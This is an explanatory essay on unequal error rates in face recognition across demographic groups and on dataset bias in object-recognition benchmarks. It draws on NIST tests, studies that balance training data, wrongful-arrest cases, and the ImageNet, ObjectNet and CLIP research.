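A face recognition algorithm can make a false match, treating two people as one, or a false non-match, failing to connect two photographs of the same person. ETCentric's *Sony Debuts Benchmark for Measuring Computer Vision Bias* repeats an example of false matches from Alice Xiang of Sony AI, in which family members in China could unlock each other's phones and make payments. Xiang suggests that the training data may have contained too few Asian faces, but relatives look alike everywhere, so the example is weak evidence about the cause.

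The association's objection doesn't settle whether recognition algorithms also have error rates that differ between groups. To measure this, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from American police records, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

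In good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. In American police photographs, they were most common among American Indians. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and the elderly than middle-aged adults. *Gender Shades*, the best-known study of bias in face recognition, tested gender classification instead, but recognition also had real gaps, and some were larger in relative terms than those in *Gender Shades*.

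### How one threshold produces unequal rates

Nearly all systems apply the same threshold to everyone, because they usually cannot adjust it to the person in the photograph. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that an algorithm's scores for pairs of different people can be shifted in one group relative to another, so the same threshold produces different false match rates even when the photographs are excellent.

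A small displacement is enough, because the threshold has to sit far out in the tail of the distribution. For example, suppose that the scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve in every group, and that the threshold is four standard deviations above the average of the first group. If another group's curve has the same shape but lies slightly higher, its false match rate rises steeply:

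| Displacement, in standard deviations | False match rate | Compared with the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 4,300 | 7 times |
| 1 | 1 in 740 | 43 times |
| 1.5 | 1 in 160 | 196 times |

The same thing happens when real scores don't follow a bell curve, as long as the tail falls off steeply. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives false match rates for one algorithm at a threshold meant to produce about 1 false match in 33,000 comparisons. At that threshold, the algorithm falsely matches about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Even the rate for Polish men is higher than intended, presumably because the group rates come from comparing people of the same sex, age and origin, who are harder to tell apart than people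 picked at random.

A researcher can hide a gap in false match rates between groups by setting a separate threshold for each group so that the rates are equal, which leaves only false non-matches to compare. Grother and colleagues complained that most academic studies did this in effect, by reporting false non-matches at a fixed false match rate rather than at a fixed threshold.

Operators who have to use one threshold can set it for the group with the highest false match rate, as NIST advises. Raising the threshold also rejects some genuine pairs, so false non-matches increase for everyone.

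### Current figures for the leading algorithms

NIST's demographic tables cover 50 groups, defined by two sexes, five age bands and five regions of birth. Region of birth is used in place of race, which the photographs' records do not include. The Federation of American Scientists analysed the March 2025 tables and found that the best algorithm overall falsely matched about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. The rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 was about 1 in 15,000 pairs, a 358-fold difference before rounding.

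Averaged over the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. Multiplying these three ratios gives about 307. The extreme gap therefore looks like the combined effect of smaller gaps by region, sex and age on the same people.

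The size of the gap depends heavily on the developer. Paravision reports on a page about its own product, *A Critical Choice*, that NIST measured its false match rate in its worst group at 0.00086, or about 1 in 1,200. The highest worst-group rate among the 25 leading algorithms was more than 24 times that. The Federation of American Scientists tracked eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions over the years. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps had grown, and the other four companies had mixed results.

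Singal reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (September 2026) that the gaps persisted in the newest results. The Security Industry Association draws a more favourable conclusion from NIST's June 2026 report, pointing out that each of the top 100 algorithms was at least 97.2% accurate even for West African women over 65, the group on which the algorithms performed worst. If this accuracy refers to false matches, as the choice of group suggests, up to 1 in 36 comparisons is a false match, while the intended rate is closer to 1 in 33,000.

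The association also cites police photographs, for which NIST does have records of race. On these, all of the top 100 algorithms correctly matched more than 99.5% of genuine pairs among Black and white men and women, and white men usually had the lowest score. This is good evidence that false non-matches no longer mainly affect Black Americans when the photographs are good. But the test compares the groups at a fixed false match rate, the practice that Grother and colleagues had criticised, so it provides little evidence about false matches. The association also notes that NIST found "undetectable" differences in 2019, but that finding applied to false matches in some of the algorithms that search whole databases.

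The association also objects to the labels. If someone applies for visas under two names, the records list one person as two, and the test counts a correct match between the photographs as a false one. The association blames such fraud for the very high false match rates among Somalis in the 2019 report, and NIST has since dropped the Somali data.

Mislabelling elsewhere could inflate the remaining gaps, but probably not by much. Any accurate algorithm would match two photographs of the same person even if they were labelled as different people, so wrong labels would raise every accurate algorithm's false match rate. If Paravision's algorithm has a rate of 0.00086 or less for every group, wrong labels can hardly explain another algorithm's rate of 1 in 50 on the same photographs. Estimates for small groups are also noisy, and the ratio of two such estimates is noisier still. The chief scientist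 of one leading company told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company finds racial gaps of only about 1.5-fold.

### Light, cameras and missed matches

False non-matches, in which two photographs of one person get a low score, instead occur mainly when the person's appearance has changed or one of the photographs is poor. Too little light hides the features of dark-skinned people, and too much washes out those of fair-skinned people. A fixed camera records the faces of very tall or very short people at an angle unless someone adjusts it.

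In the 2019 results, Black and white people had the lowest false non-match rates in American police photographs, which are taken with equipment standardised to work well for all races. In photographs taken by border officers, who work quickly and in worse conditions, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had more false non-matches than others. This fits the explanation that the photography caused much of the gap, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because the people in the two collections also differ.

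Image quality also affects the overall level of error. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the best algorithm for police photographs misses about one genuine match in 500, but about one in 30 when it matches kiosk photographs to visa portraits. Surveillance camera images are usually worse than kiosk photographs, and no large collection of them has known identities and demographic records, so nobody knows how much error rates differ between groups for these images.

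Critics have accused NIST of testing on unrealistically good photographs. NIST replies that false match rates differ widely between groups even in good photographs. Poor photographs may widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm, and researchers cannot yet predict which.

### Algorithms developed in Asia

One pattern in the 2019 results points towards training data. Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and NIST reported that algorithms from Asia showed no dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. A 2011 study had already found that Western algorithms were better at recognising white faces and East Asian algorithms at recognising East Asian ones.

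Patrick Grother, who led the NIST study, called this "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might produce fairer results, but he said the study had not explored causes. NIST had only the finished algorithms, not their training data, and developers in China and the United States may differ in more than the faces they collect. In later slides, NIST was much firmer, attributing the gaps in false matches to developers who neither train on diverse data nor train their algorithms to equalise the rates.

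The proposed mechanism is plausible. The Federation of American Scientists imagines a training set that includes only one Black person. The algorithm could separate that person from everyone else by skin colour alone, so training would not reward learning the features that distinguish one Black person from another. The algorithm would then give high similarity scores to pairs of different Black people, which is the displacement described above. Testing whether this mechanism accounts for most of the gap in real systems would require experiments that change only the training mix.

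### A test set built with consent

NIST's photographs are not public, so researchers elsewhere have had to test on pictures from the web, mostly of people who never agreed to this use. In November 2025, Sony AI released an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025). It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or regions, all of whom gave informed consent and were paid. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from the pictures. The terms of use allow testing but forbid training, with a narrow exception for work on detecting or reducing bias.

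Nature Asia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that Sony's team compared its FHIBE dataset with 27 existing datasets and found it more diverse and stronger on consent. The team also used FHIBE to test general-purpose models that answer questions about images. According to the technology news site Dataconomy, when asked about crimes the person in a photograph might have committed, the models gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry, people with darker skin, and people who use the pronouns "he/him".

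Even a well-funded team that aimed for broad coverage could not get the mix of people it wanted. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, state that the team planned for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. The companies that recruited participants found too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. They also recruited only people who could pass a short English test, and excluded residents of mainland China and four American states, including California and Texas. FHIBE's gaps are very different from those of the news photographs, but both result from how people were selected.

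The dataset's small size limits the error rates it can be used to measure. An average group has about 40 people, who form 780 different pairs. That is enough to detect a false match rate of 1 in 50, but an algorithm with a rate of 1 in 15,000 would most likely make no false matches. NIST can measure rates that low because it compares more than a billion pairs.

### From a false match to an arrest

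Police usually compare a face with a whole database, which creates many chances for a false match. In an example from NIST's slides, the database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between two women, 1 in 10 million between two men, and zero between a woman and a man. Searching for a woman who is not in the database produces an average of 20,000 × 0.00001 = 0.2 false matches, and searching for a man who is not in it produces 80,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.008. A thousand such searches for each sex would produce about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, even though 80% of the people in the database are men. The totals depend on the algorithm, who is in the database and whom the police search for.

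Error rates also depend on the confidence threshold the operator chooses. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software, at its default threshold of 80%, to compare the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software falsely matched 28 members, about 40% of them people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. Amazon, which recommended a threshold of 99% for police work, ran a similar test at that threshold against 850,000 images and reported no false matches.

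*AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by the software vendor CaraComp, cites research behind a London police pilot of face matching on officers' phones, in which Black women had the highest false positive rate of any group, 9.9%. This figure may come from searches of a database, where the rate depends on the number of faces and on the threshold. If so, it is not comparable with NIST's rates for single pairs of faces.

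By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face recognition match, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested was Christopher Gatlin. Police had searched for a man who assaulted a security guard, using a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and the program returned Gatlin as a possible match. Officers then steered the guard towards identifying Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper, and arrested him without other evidence. He spent 17 months in jail and needed two years to clear his name.

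The connection between such arrests and the unequal rates in NIST's tables is uncertain. Investigators have often run searches without a similarity threshold, so the program always returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say 50. If the culprit is not in the database, all 50 are innocent, whatever group they belong to. Grother and colleagues therefore considered an algorithm's differences in false match rates between groups immaterial to this kind of search, and thought that how people judged the candidates mattered instead. The make-up of police databases could also explain why most of those arrested were Black, and nine cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

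The case for regulating how people use the technology does not depend on settling this. Better training data would not have made Gatlin's picture clearer, but a rule against searching with unclear pictures would have prevented the search. In another case, detectives had an image too poor to give results, so they searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought the suspect looked like him.

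The Federation of American Scientists doubts that a human check would remove most of the danger, as some commentators think, because people tend to fail on the same difficult pictures as the algorithms and are worse at recognising faces of other races. A program's suggestion also influences the people who check it. New York's police treat a match only as a lead and have a specialist unit review it, yet they arrested Trevis Williams after the victim picked him from a photo line-up. Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described.

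Police departments do not always follow such rules. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that New York's police skipped a supervisor's check in about a third of some 26,000 searches. Police in Jacksonville, Florida, made wrongful arrests after treating the facial recognition program's suggested matches as sufficient grounds, according to McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026).

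## Whether balancing face datasets removes the gap

A common explanation for these gaps is that training reduces a network's total error over all the training photographs. If most of them show one group, the network reduces the total fastest by learning to tell members of that group apart, and it learns less about everyone else. On this explanation, if every group had the same number of people and photographs, the network should become equally good at all of them.

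Experiments can test this explanation. If it is right, equal numbers from each group should produce equal accuracy, increasing one group's share should favour that group, and networks should learn to recognise each group best from that group's own photographs. Researchers built a training set around this idea, BUPT-Balancedface, which has about 1.3 million photographs of 28,000 celebrities. It includes 7,000 people in each of four categories, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. A companion test set, Racial Faces in the Wild, has 6,000 pairs of photographs per category. A network must decide whether each pair shows one person or two, and guessing would be right half the time.

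### Eighty-nine racial mixes

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, trained networks on 89 mixes of the four categories. Every mix had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each, so only the proportions changed. The table gives some results for ArcFace, a standard method of training face recognition networks. The spread is the standard deviation of the four accuracies, in percentage points, and would be zero if the accuracies were equal.

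| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 3.7 |
| 30% African, the rest equal | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 2.9 |
| 60% African, the rest equal | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 3.1 |
| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 3.9 |
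| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.8 |

Training on equal shares of each group left a nine-point gap in accuracy between Caucasian faces and African or Asian ones. The mix with 60% African faces was at least as accurate in every category, and its accuracy varied less between categories.

The mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces gave the most even accuracy across groups, but it was less accurate than equal shares for all four groups, and almost nine points less accurate for Caucasian faces. Ranking training sets only by the spread in accuracy between groups would still put this mix first.

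The advantage of 30% African faces over 25% is less certain than it looks in the table. Gwilliam and colleagues give no margins of error for the 89 mixes, and an accuracy of 75% on 6,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of pairs alone. A mix that differed from the 30% one by only about 80 people had a spread of 3.5. The 22 mixes closest to equal shares had a typical spread of 3.4, so chance probably made the spread a little larger in the run with exactly equal shares. The general tendency for more African faces to reduce the spread is more convincing, because mixes with 40%, 60% and 100% African faces all had spreads of about 3.

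Networks trained on a single category did not fit the explanation either. Here each ArcFace network learned from all 7,000 people in one category, and the accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Trained on | African faces | Asian faces | Caucasian faces | Indian faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
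| Indian | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Training on a group's own photographs worked best for African and Caucasian faces. For Asian and Indian faces, training on photographs of either African or Caucasian people worked better than training on the group's own.

This could come from the photographs rather than the people in them. Gwilliam and colleagues measured how much of each picture the face occupies, and found that the Asian and Indian training photographs had many more large faces than the test photographs did. They argue that face size cannot explain everything. If it were the only thing keeping balance from working, an even split between African and Caucasian faces should have been the fairest mix, but it left those two groups seven points apart. They also point out that the dataset puts everyone into one of four categories, which sometimes don't match how people describe themselves.

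The training mix still mattered a great deal. With no African people in training, accuracy on African faces was between 55% and 66%, not far above guessing. With 667 African people, 13% of the set, it was between 69% and 72%, and with an equal share of 1,250 it was 71.7%. Accuracy dropped mainly when a group was left out, and making the shares exactly equal had no special effect.

### Fewer white faces and more women

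Systems in *Gender Shades* and the government tests often did best on white faces, so one might try to narrow the gap by training on fewer of them. Gong, Liu and Jain (2020), in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, removed white people from BUPT-Balancedface and kept the other three categories complete. The spread in accuracy across the four groups first rose from 0.58 to 0.82 percentage points when half the white people were removed, then fell to 0.48 with a seventh of them left and 0.44 with none. Removing all of them also lowered average accuracy from 95.2% to 92.7%, with declines in all four groups.

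Even the network that had seen no white faces was slightly more accurate on white faces than on Black or East Asian ones. Gong and colleagues conclude that either white faces are intrinsically easier to verify or the white test pairs are less challenging. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It also removed people from the training set without replacing them, so some of the lost accuracy may come from having less data rather than from the changed mix.

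*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) describes experiments in which Vítor Albiero and colleagues tested whether balanced training data removes the gap between men and women. They trained networks from scratch on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of photographs of each. The networks still gave pairs of different women higher similarity scores than pairs of different men, and gave two photographs of the same woman lower scores than two of the same man. Women were therefore at a disadvantage for both false matches and false non-matches.

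The team then kept the total at about 22,500 people and varied the share of women. They tested on police-style photographs, at a threshold that allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons. With equal numbers of men and women in training, the network accepted 99.2% of genuine pairs for white men and 97.5% for white women. With 75% women, the figures were 98.6% and 97.6%, and with women only, they were 90.9% and 97.7%. Raising the share of women above half barely improved women's results, and the gap narrowed because men's results got worse.

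Albiero's team balanced their larger collection by discarding about 37,000 of its 59,600 men. With their best training method, the network trained with those men included accepted 99.4% of white women's genuine pairs, while the one trained on the balanced set accepted 99.1%, although both had learned from the same women. With an older training method, however, the balanced set gave better results for women by five points. The effect of balancing therefore depends on the training method as well as on the data.

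### Why equal numbers give unequal results

Some groups may need more examples than others. Suppose, as a simple model, that a group's error rate is *c*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of its people in training and *c* measures how hard they are to tell apart. Let one group have twice the *c* of another. If each has 5,000 people, their error rates might be 4% and 8%. Equal error rates would require four times as many people from the harder group, so a set of 10,000 would need 2,000 and 8,000. Both groups would then have an error rate of 6.3%, slightly worse than the previous average of 6%. (The model ignores whatever a network learns about one group from another, which the single-category results suggest is a lot.)

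Some evidence suggests that women are the harder group in this sense. When Albiero's team merged similar faces into clusters, women's faces merged sooner than men's, and the difference was largest where women had the largest excess of false matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* takes this to mean that female faces are inherently more similar. But the similarity was measured by a network trained on a set in which only 27% of the people were women. The balanced networks also produced more false matches for women, which supports the inherent explanation but doesn't prove it.

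Missed matches seem to have a different cause, and the evidence for it is better. Women's hair often covers their ears and the sides of their faces. In most of the police-style photographs of women, the visible face took up 25% to 45% of the picture, compared with 45% to 70% for men. Albiero's team masked every picture to the area where women's faces usually show, then paired each woman's picture with a man's that had a similar visible area. Without retraining, women's rate of missed matches became equal to or slightly lower than men's, for both Black and white people. False matches remained more common among women.

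The evidence didn't support other plausible causes. Balancing the width, height or proportions of male and female faces made no visible difference. The same review describes a study by Krishnapriya and colleagues of pairs of different Black men whom networks had nearly mistaken for one person. These men had the same distribution of skin tones as men in ordinary pairs. The comparison is within one group, so it doesn't explain differences between groups, but it makes dark skin alone an unlikely cause of false matches.

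It is also unclear whether to equalise the number of people, photographs, or photographs per person. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people in each category and ten photographs of each person, then compared two ways of adding 12,500 photographs to one category. Adding five photographs of each existing person nearly always raised accuracy more than adding ten photographs each of 1,250 new people. Two groups with the same number of people can therefore give a network very different amounts to learn from, even if the category labels make sense.

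### Methods that narrowed the gap

Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, reject the assumption that every person in a category represents it equally well. They trained a classifier to give each photograph four scores, one for each category in BUPT-Balancedface, and treated the scores as a continuous label. They repeatedly found the category whose members scored lowest on average for their own label, and removed its lowest-scoring person. In the most successful version, a person's score was the sum over all their photographs, which favours people with more photographs.

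Removing an eighth of the people this way reduced the spread from 1.39 points to 0.97 and left average accuracy at 94.8%. Removing the same number at random left the spread at 1.39 and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Other versions reduced the spread further but lowered accuracy more. One that removed half the people reduced the spread to 0.55, but average accuracy fell by three points, and accuracy on African faces fell from 93.4% to 91.0%.

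The team's own results give uneven support to the idea that typical members are more informative. They removed half the people from one category at a time, keeping either the highest or the lowest scorers. For African faces, accuracy was 92.8% with the highest scorers and 90.0% with the lowest. The choice made no difference for Asian faces and hardly any for Caucasian faces. A low score can mean that a person's label is wrong or that their features fit more than one category. Removing people whose features fit more than one category could make a system worse for them, and results reported only for the four categories would not show this.

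Synthetic faces avoid the shortage of suitable photographs. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, trained a generator on numerical descriptions of about 50,000 real faces. The generator produces descriptions of invented people with a chosen age, race and sex, and a second program turns these into pictures. For face recognition, they made 500,000 pictures, 50 of each person, with these attributes uniformly distributed. They measured fairness by dividing the worst-off racial group's rate of missed matches by the overall rate, at a threshold that accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people as a match. The ratio averaged 1.10 over five standard test sets for networks trained on these pictures, compared with 1.53 and 1.28 for networks trained on two other synthetic collections.

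Balance may not be the reason for the difference. The network that produced the 1.53 was smaller and was trained on about 300,000 pictures. Karpukhin and colleagues also acknowledge that their network was less accurate overall. Lower accuracy can make groups look more equal because it limits how high the ratio can go. If a system misses half of all genuine pairs, no group can have a ratio above 2, while a system that misses 1% could have a ratio of 100. The ratio also leaves out false matches, where the government tests found the largest gaps.

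Most of the other studies have a similar weakness, according to Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*. Researchers usually report each group's accuracy at the threshold that works best for that group instead of at a shared threshold. Gaps between groups can shrink on one measure and grow on the other. When Linghu's team replaced an ordinary network with a larger one, the spread in accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.67 points, but false matches became more unequal.

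They measured that inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all groups have the same false match rate and 1 if one group has all the false matches. By this measure, balancing sometimes helped. On the Balanced Faces in the Wild test set, an ordinary network scored 0.44 after training on BUPT-Balancedface and 0.82 after training on a larger set with roughly the world's racial mix. On another test set, Racial Faces in the Wild, it scored 0.64 with either training set.

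Linghu's team changed the training objective, the quantity that training tries to reduce. ArcFace pulls each photograph towards a central point for its person and pushes it away from other people's central points. In use, however, a system compares photographs directly, and false matches come from the few pairs of strangers who look most alike. To separate such pairs, the new objective adds a term that pushes each photograph away from the ten most similar photographs in the current batch that show other people in the same racial category. This requires racial labels during training but not in use.

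With the larger network and balanced training data, the change reduced the Gini coefficient on Balanced Faces in the Wild from 0.64 to 0.34 and raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 78.0% to 79.9%. With the smaller network, the coefficient fell only from 0.44 to 0.42. The improvements on Racial Faces in the Wild are hard to interpret. All the coefficients reported for that test set are very close to multiples of 1/33, which is what the formula gives when there are eleven false matches in total. With so few, moving one false match from one group to another would be enough to lower the coefficient from 0.64 to 0.58, the improvement reported for the smaller network.

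These methods show that the gap can be narrowed without reducing accuracy. They narrowed it by choosing which people to include or which pairs to push apart, and two of the three started from a dataset that was already balanced in numbers.

### Trading reflection for coverage

Builders of a balanced face dataset aim for coverage and give up reflection to get it. In Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's Census experiment, giving up reflection for coverage could lower average accuracy, because most people belong to the large groups, and a coverage sample has fewer records from those groups than a reflective sample does.

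We can use the model above for faces to estimate roughly what each side gains and loses. Suppose two groups are equally hard to predict and make up 90% and 10% of the population, and that reaching a 5% error rate takes 5,000 records.

| Records from each group | Larger group's error | Smaller group's error | Average in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 and 1,000 (reflection) | 3.7% | 11.2% | 4.5% |
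| 8,100 and 1,900 | 3.9% | 8.1% | 4.3% |
| 5,000 and 5,000 (coverage) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Coverage cuts the smaller group's error by more than half but raises the average error by half a point. Reflection does not minimise the average error either, because the thousandth record from a small group reduces error more than the nine-thousandth from a large one. Under this model, the average error is lowest when the smaller group gets nearly twice its proportional share of the records.

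## Photographs of everyday objects, from ImageNet to web-scale collections

Someone who wants to balance a face dataset can start from a short list of groups, but no such list exists for chairs, mugs or bicycles. From the 2000s on, people who collected photographs of objects therefore mostly sought variety by gathering large numbers of images from the web. The best known of their collections, ImageNet, appeared in 2009. Its builders searched Flickr and similar sites for the names of objects and paid online workers to pick out the correct pictures. The version most researchers use has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and more recent collections have hundreds of millions or billions.

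### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

If two collections were random samples of the same visual world, nobody could tell from a picture which collection it belonged to. Torralba and Efros (2011) tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets, then had it identify the source of images it had not seen. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing, and its accuracy was still improving as they added training images.

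Some of this was to be expected, since some builders had looked for street scenes and others for single objects. But when Torralba and Efros gave the classifier only cars cropped from images in five datasets, it still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. The cars in Caltech-101 mostly appeared in side view, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

Programs trained on one dataset did much worse on the others. Torralba and Efros scored them by average precision, which is 100 if a program ranks every picture with a car above every picture without one. The scores averaged 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Some test sets were easier than others, which also affected these averages. For example, a program trained on ImageNet to find people scored higher on the other datasets than on ImageNet. It is safer to compare scores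 on a single test set. On ImageNet's cars, the program trained on ImageNet scored 57.4, and the programs trained on the other five datasets averaged 29.4.

Torralba and Efros suspected several causes of dataset bias. Keyword searches return only certain kinds of picture, and photographers tend to shoot objects in similar ways. Almost every mug that Google's image search returned had its handle on the right. Labellers disagree about whether something is grass or a lawn. A program also learns to tell cars from other things using pictures without cars, which are a small sample of everything else in the world. If every boat in a dataset is on water, and few pictures show lakes or rivers without boats, a program can find boats by looking for water. Water is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the concept.

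In every comparison Torralba and Efros calculated, a training example from another dataset was worth less than one from the dataset used for testing. On the test set of PASCAL VOC, a standard benchmark, a training example of a car from the LabelMe dataset was worth 0.26 of one from PASCAL. PASCAL had 1,250 training cars, and they estimated that even a modest improvement would take another 50,000 from LabelMe.

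They could not say how far any of the datasets was from the visual world itself, because that would have required an unbiased sample of the visual world for comparison.

### ImageNet's test set, built a second time

Testing a model on new images collected by a dataset's original method is a gentler test than switching to another dataset. Researchers had compared models on the same 50,000 ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so some of their progress might have been specific to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images. They searched Flickr for pictures uploaded in the same period as the originals and gave workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, much the same instructions that ImageNet's workers had received.

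Nearly all the models lost between 11 and 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is about one point. Too much tuning on the old images is not a good explanation either, since it should have hurt the later models most, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Their accuracies followed a straight line:

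new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model with 60% accuracy on the old test set would get about 46% on the new one, and a model with 80% would get about 69%, so the better model loses less. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's old score by the same amount, which this pattern would not reveal.

Recht and colleagues thought that the new pictures were slightly harder. In the labelling task, workers looked at a grid of 48 pictures and picked those that showed, say, a throne. The share of workers who picked a picture is its selection frequency, which averaged 71% for the original test pictures. The researchers then made three test sets from the same pool of candidates, using three rules, and removed the wrongly labelled pictures from each by hand.

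| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's selection frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take pictures with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten most often picked per category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by 14 points, about as much as accuracy varied across nearly all the tested neural networks from 2012 to 2018. The top row is odd because its pictures matched the originals on the measure meant to capture difficulty, yet the models' accuracy was still almost 12 points lower on them.

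*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) finds most of the answer in the matching, and explains it with coins. If you flip a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of fair coins ten times each, and keep only the fair coins that came up heads every time, those coins will have the same record as the two-headed ones, but about half of their next flips will be tails.

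Selection frequencies behave similarly because each is an estimate from about ten workers. Most candidates from Flickr were poor pictures, so a score of 75% was probably too high. ImageNet's own pictures had already passed a filter, so the same score was more likely to be too low. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each picture to 40 new workers, the originals averaged 85.2% and the Flickr pictures matched to them averaged 80.7%. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

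The models therefore handled new pictures of the same kind much better than it had seemed. But the correction also raises doubts about what an accuracy figure means, because a difference of under five points in how readily people recognise the pictures was associated with a difference of about eight points in accuracy. A procedure that includes human judgement is also hard to reproduce, even for people who are trying to.

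### Chairs on their sides

Both of these test sets came from Flickr, where people post pictures that they want others to see. Few people post a picture of a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid almost 6,000 online workers to take such pictures in their own homes. Each worker picked an object from a list, without seeing an example of it, and a phone app assigned a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. The app drew a box on the screen with the object's front and top marked, and the worker turned the object until it lined up with the box. 50,000 photographs in 313 categories remained after checking.

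ImageNet has 113 of those categories. Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these than on ImageNet itself. ResNet-152, a widely used network, got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people got about 95% right.

The app chose rooms and rotations at random and offered rarely photographed objects more often, so ObjectNet covers a wide range of conditions but doesn't reflect how often they occur. Most chairs stand on their legs, for example. A robot in an ordinary home would see far fewer awkward views than ObjectNet contains, so the drop in accuracy overstates how often it would misidentify objects there. On the other hand, all of ObjectNet's objects are small enough to pick up and safe to handle, and few are partly hidden.

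The contribution of angle and background to the drop is less clear than Barbu and colleagues suggest. For each category, they ranked the rooms from best to worst by the network's accuracy, then averaged over categories, and did the same for rotations and camera angles. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for angles. But ranking by measured accuracy produces a gap even when the differences are due to chance. Each category has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room, so a network with the same 30% chance of being right in every room would still show a gap of about 15 points between its best and worst rooms.

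*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) has better evidence that surroundings matter. Cropping the pictures to the object raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points for every network tested, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. Cropping also makes the object bigger in the picture, so removing the background may not explain the whole gain. Even after cropping, the networks did considerably worse than on ImageNet.

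Examples from ObjectNet did not quickly fix the problem. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per category, and accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per category had typically added about 37 points. With 64 per category, half of ObjectNet, accuracy reached only 50%. (Retraining the whole network might have helped more.)

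### Hundreds of millions of captioned pictures

Another response was to train on far more pictures. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions instead of images labelled from a fixed list of categories. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, and training makes the lists similar when a picture and caption belong together and dissimilar otherwise. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a chair", and CLIP chooses the caption whose list is most similar to the picture's. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the categories.

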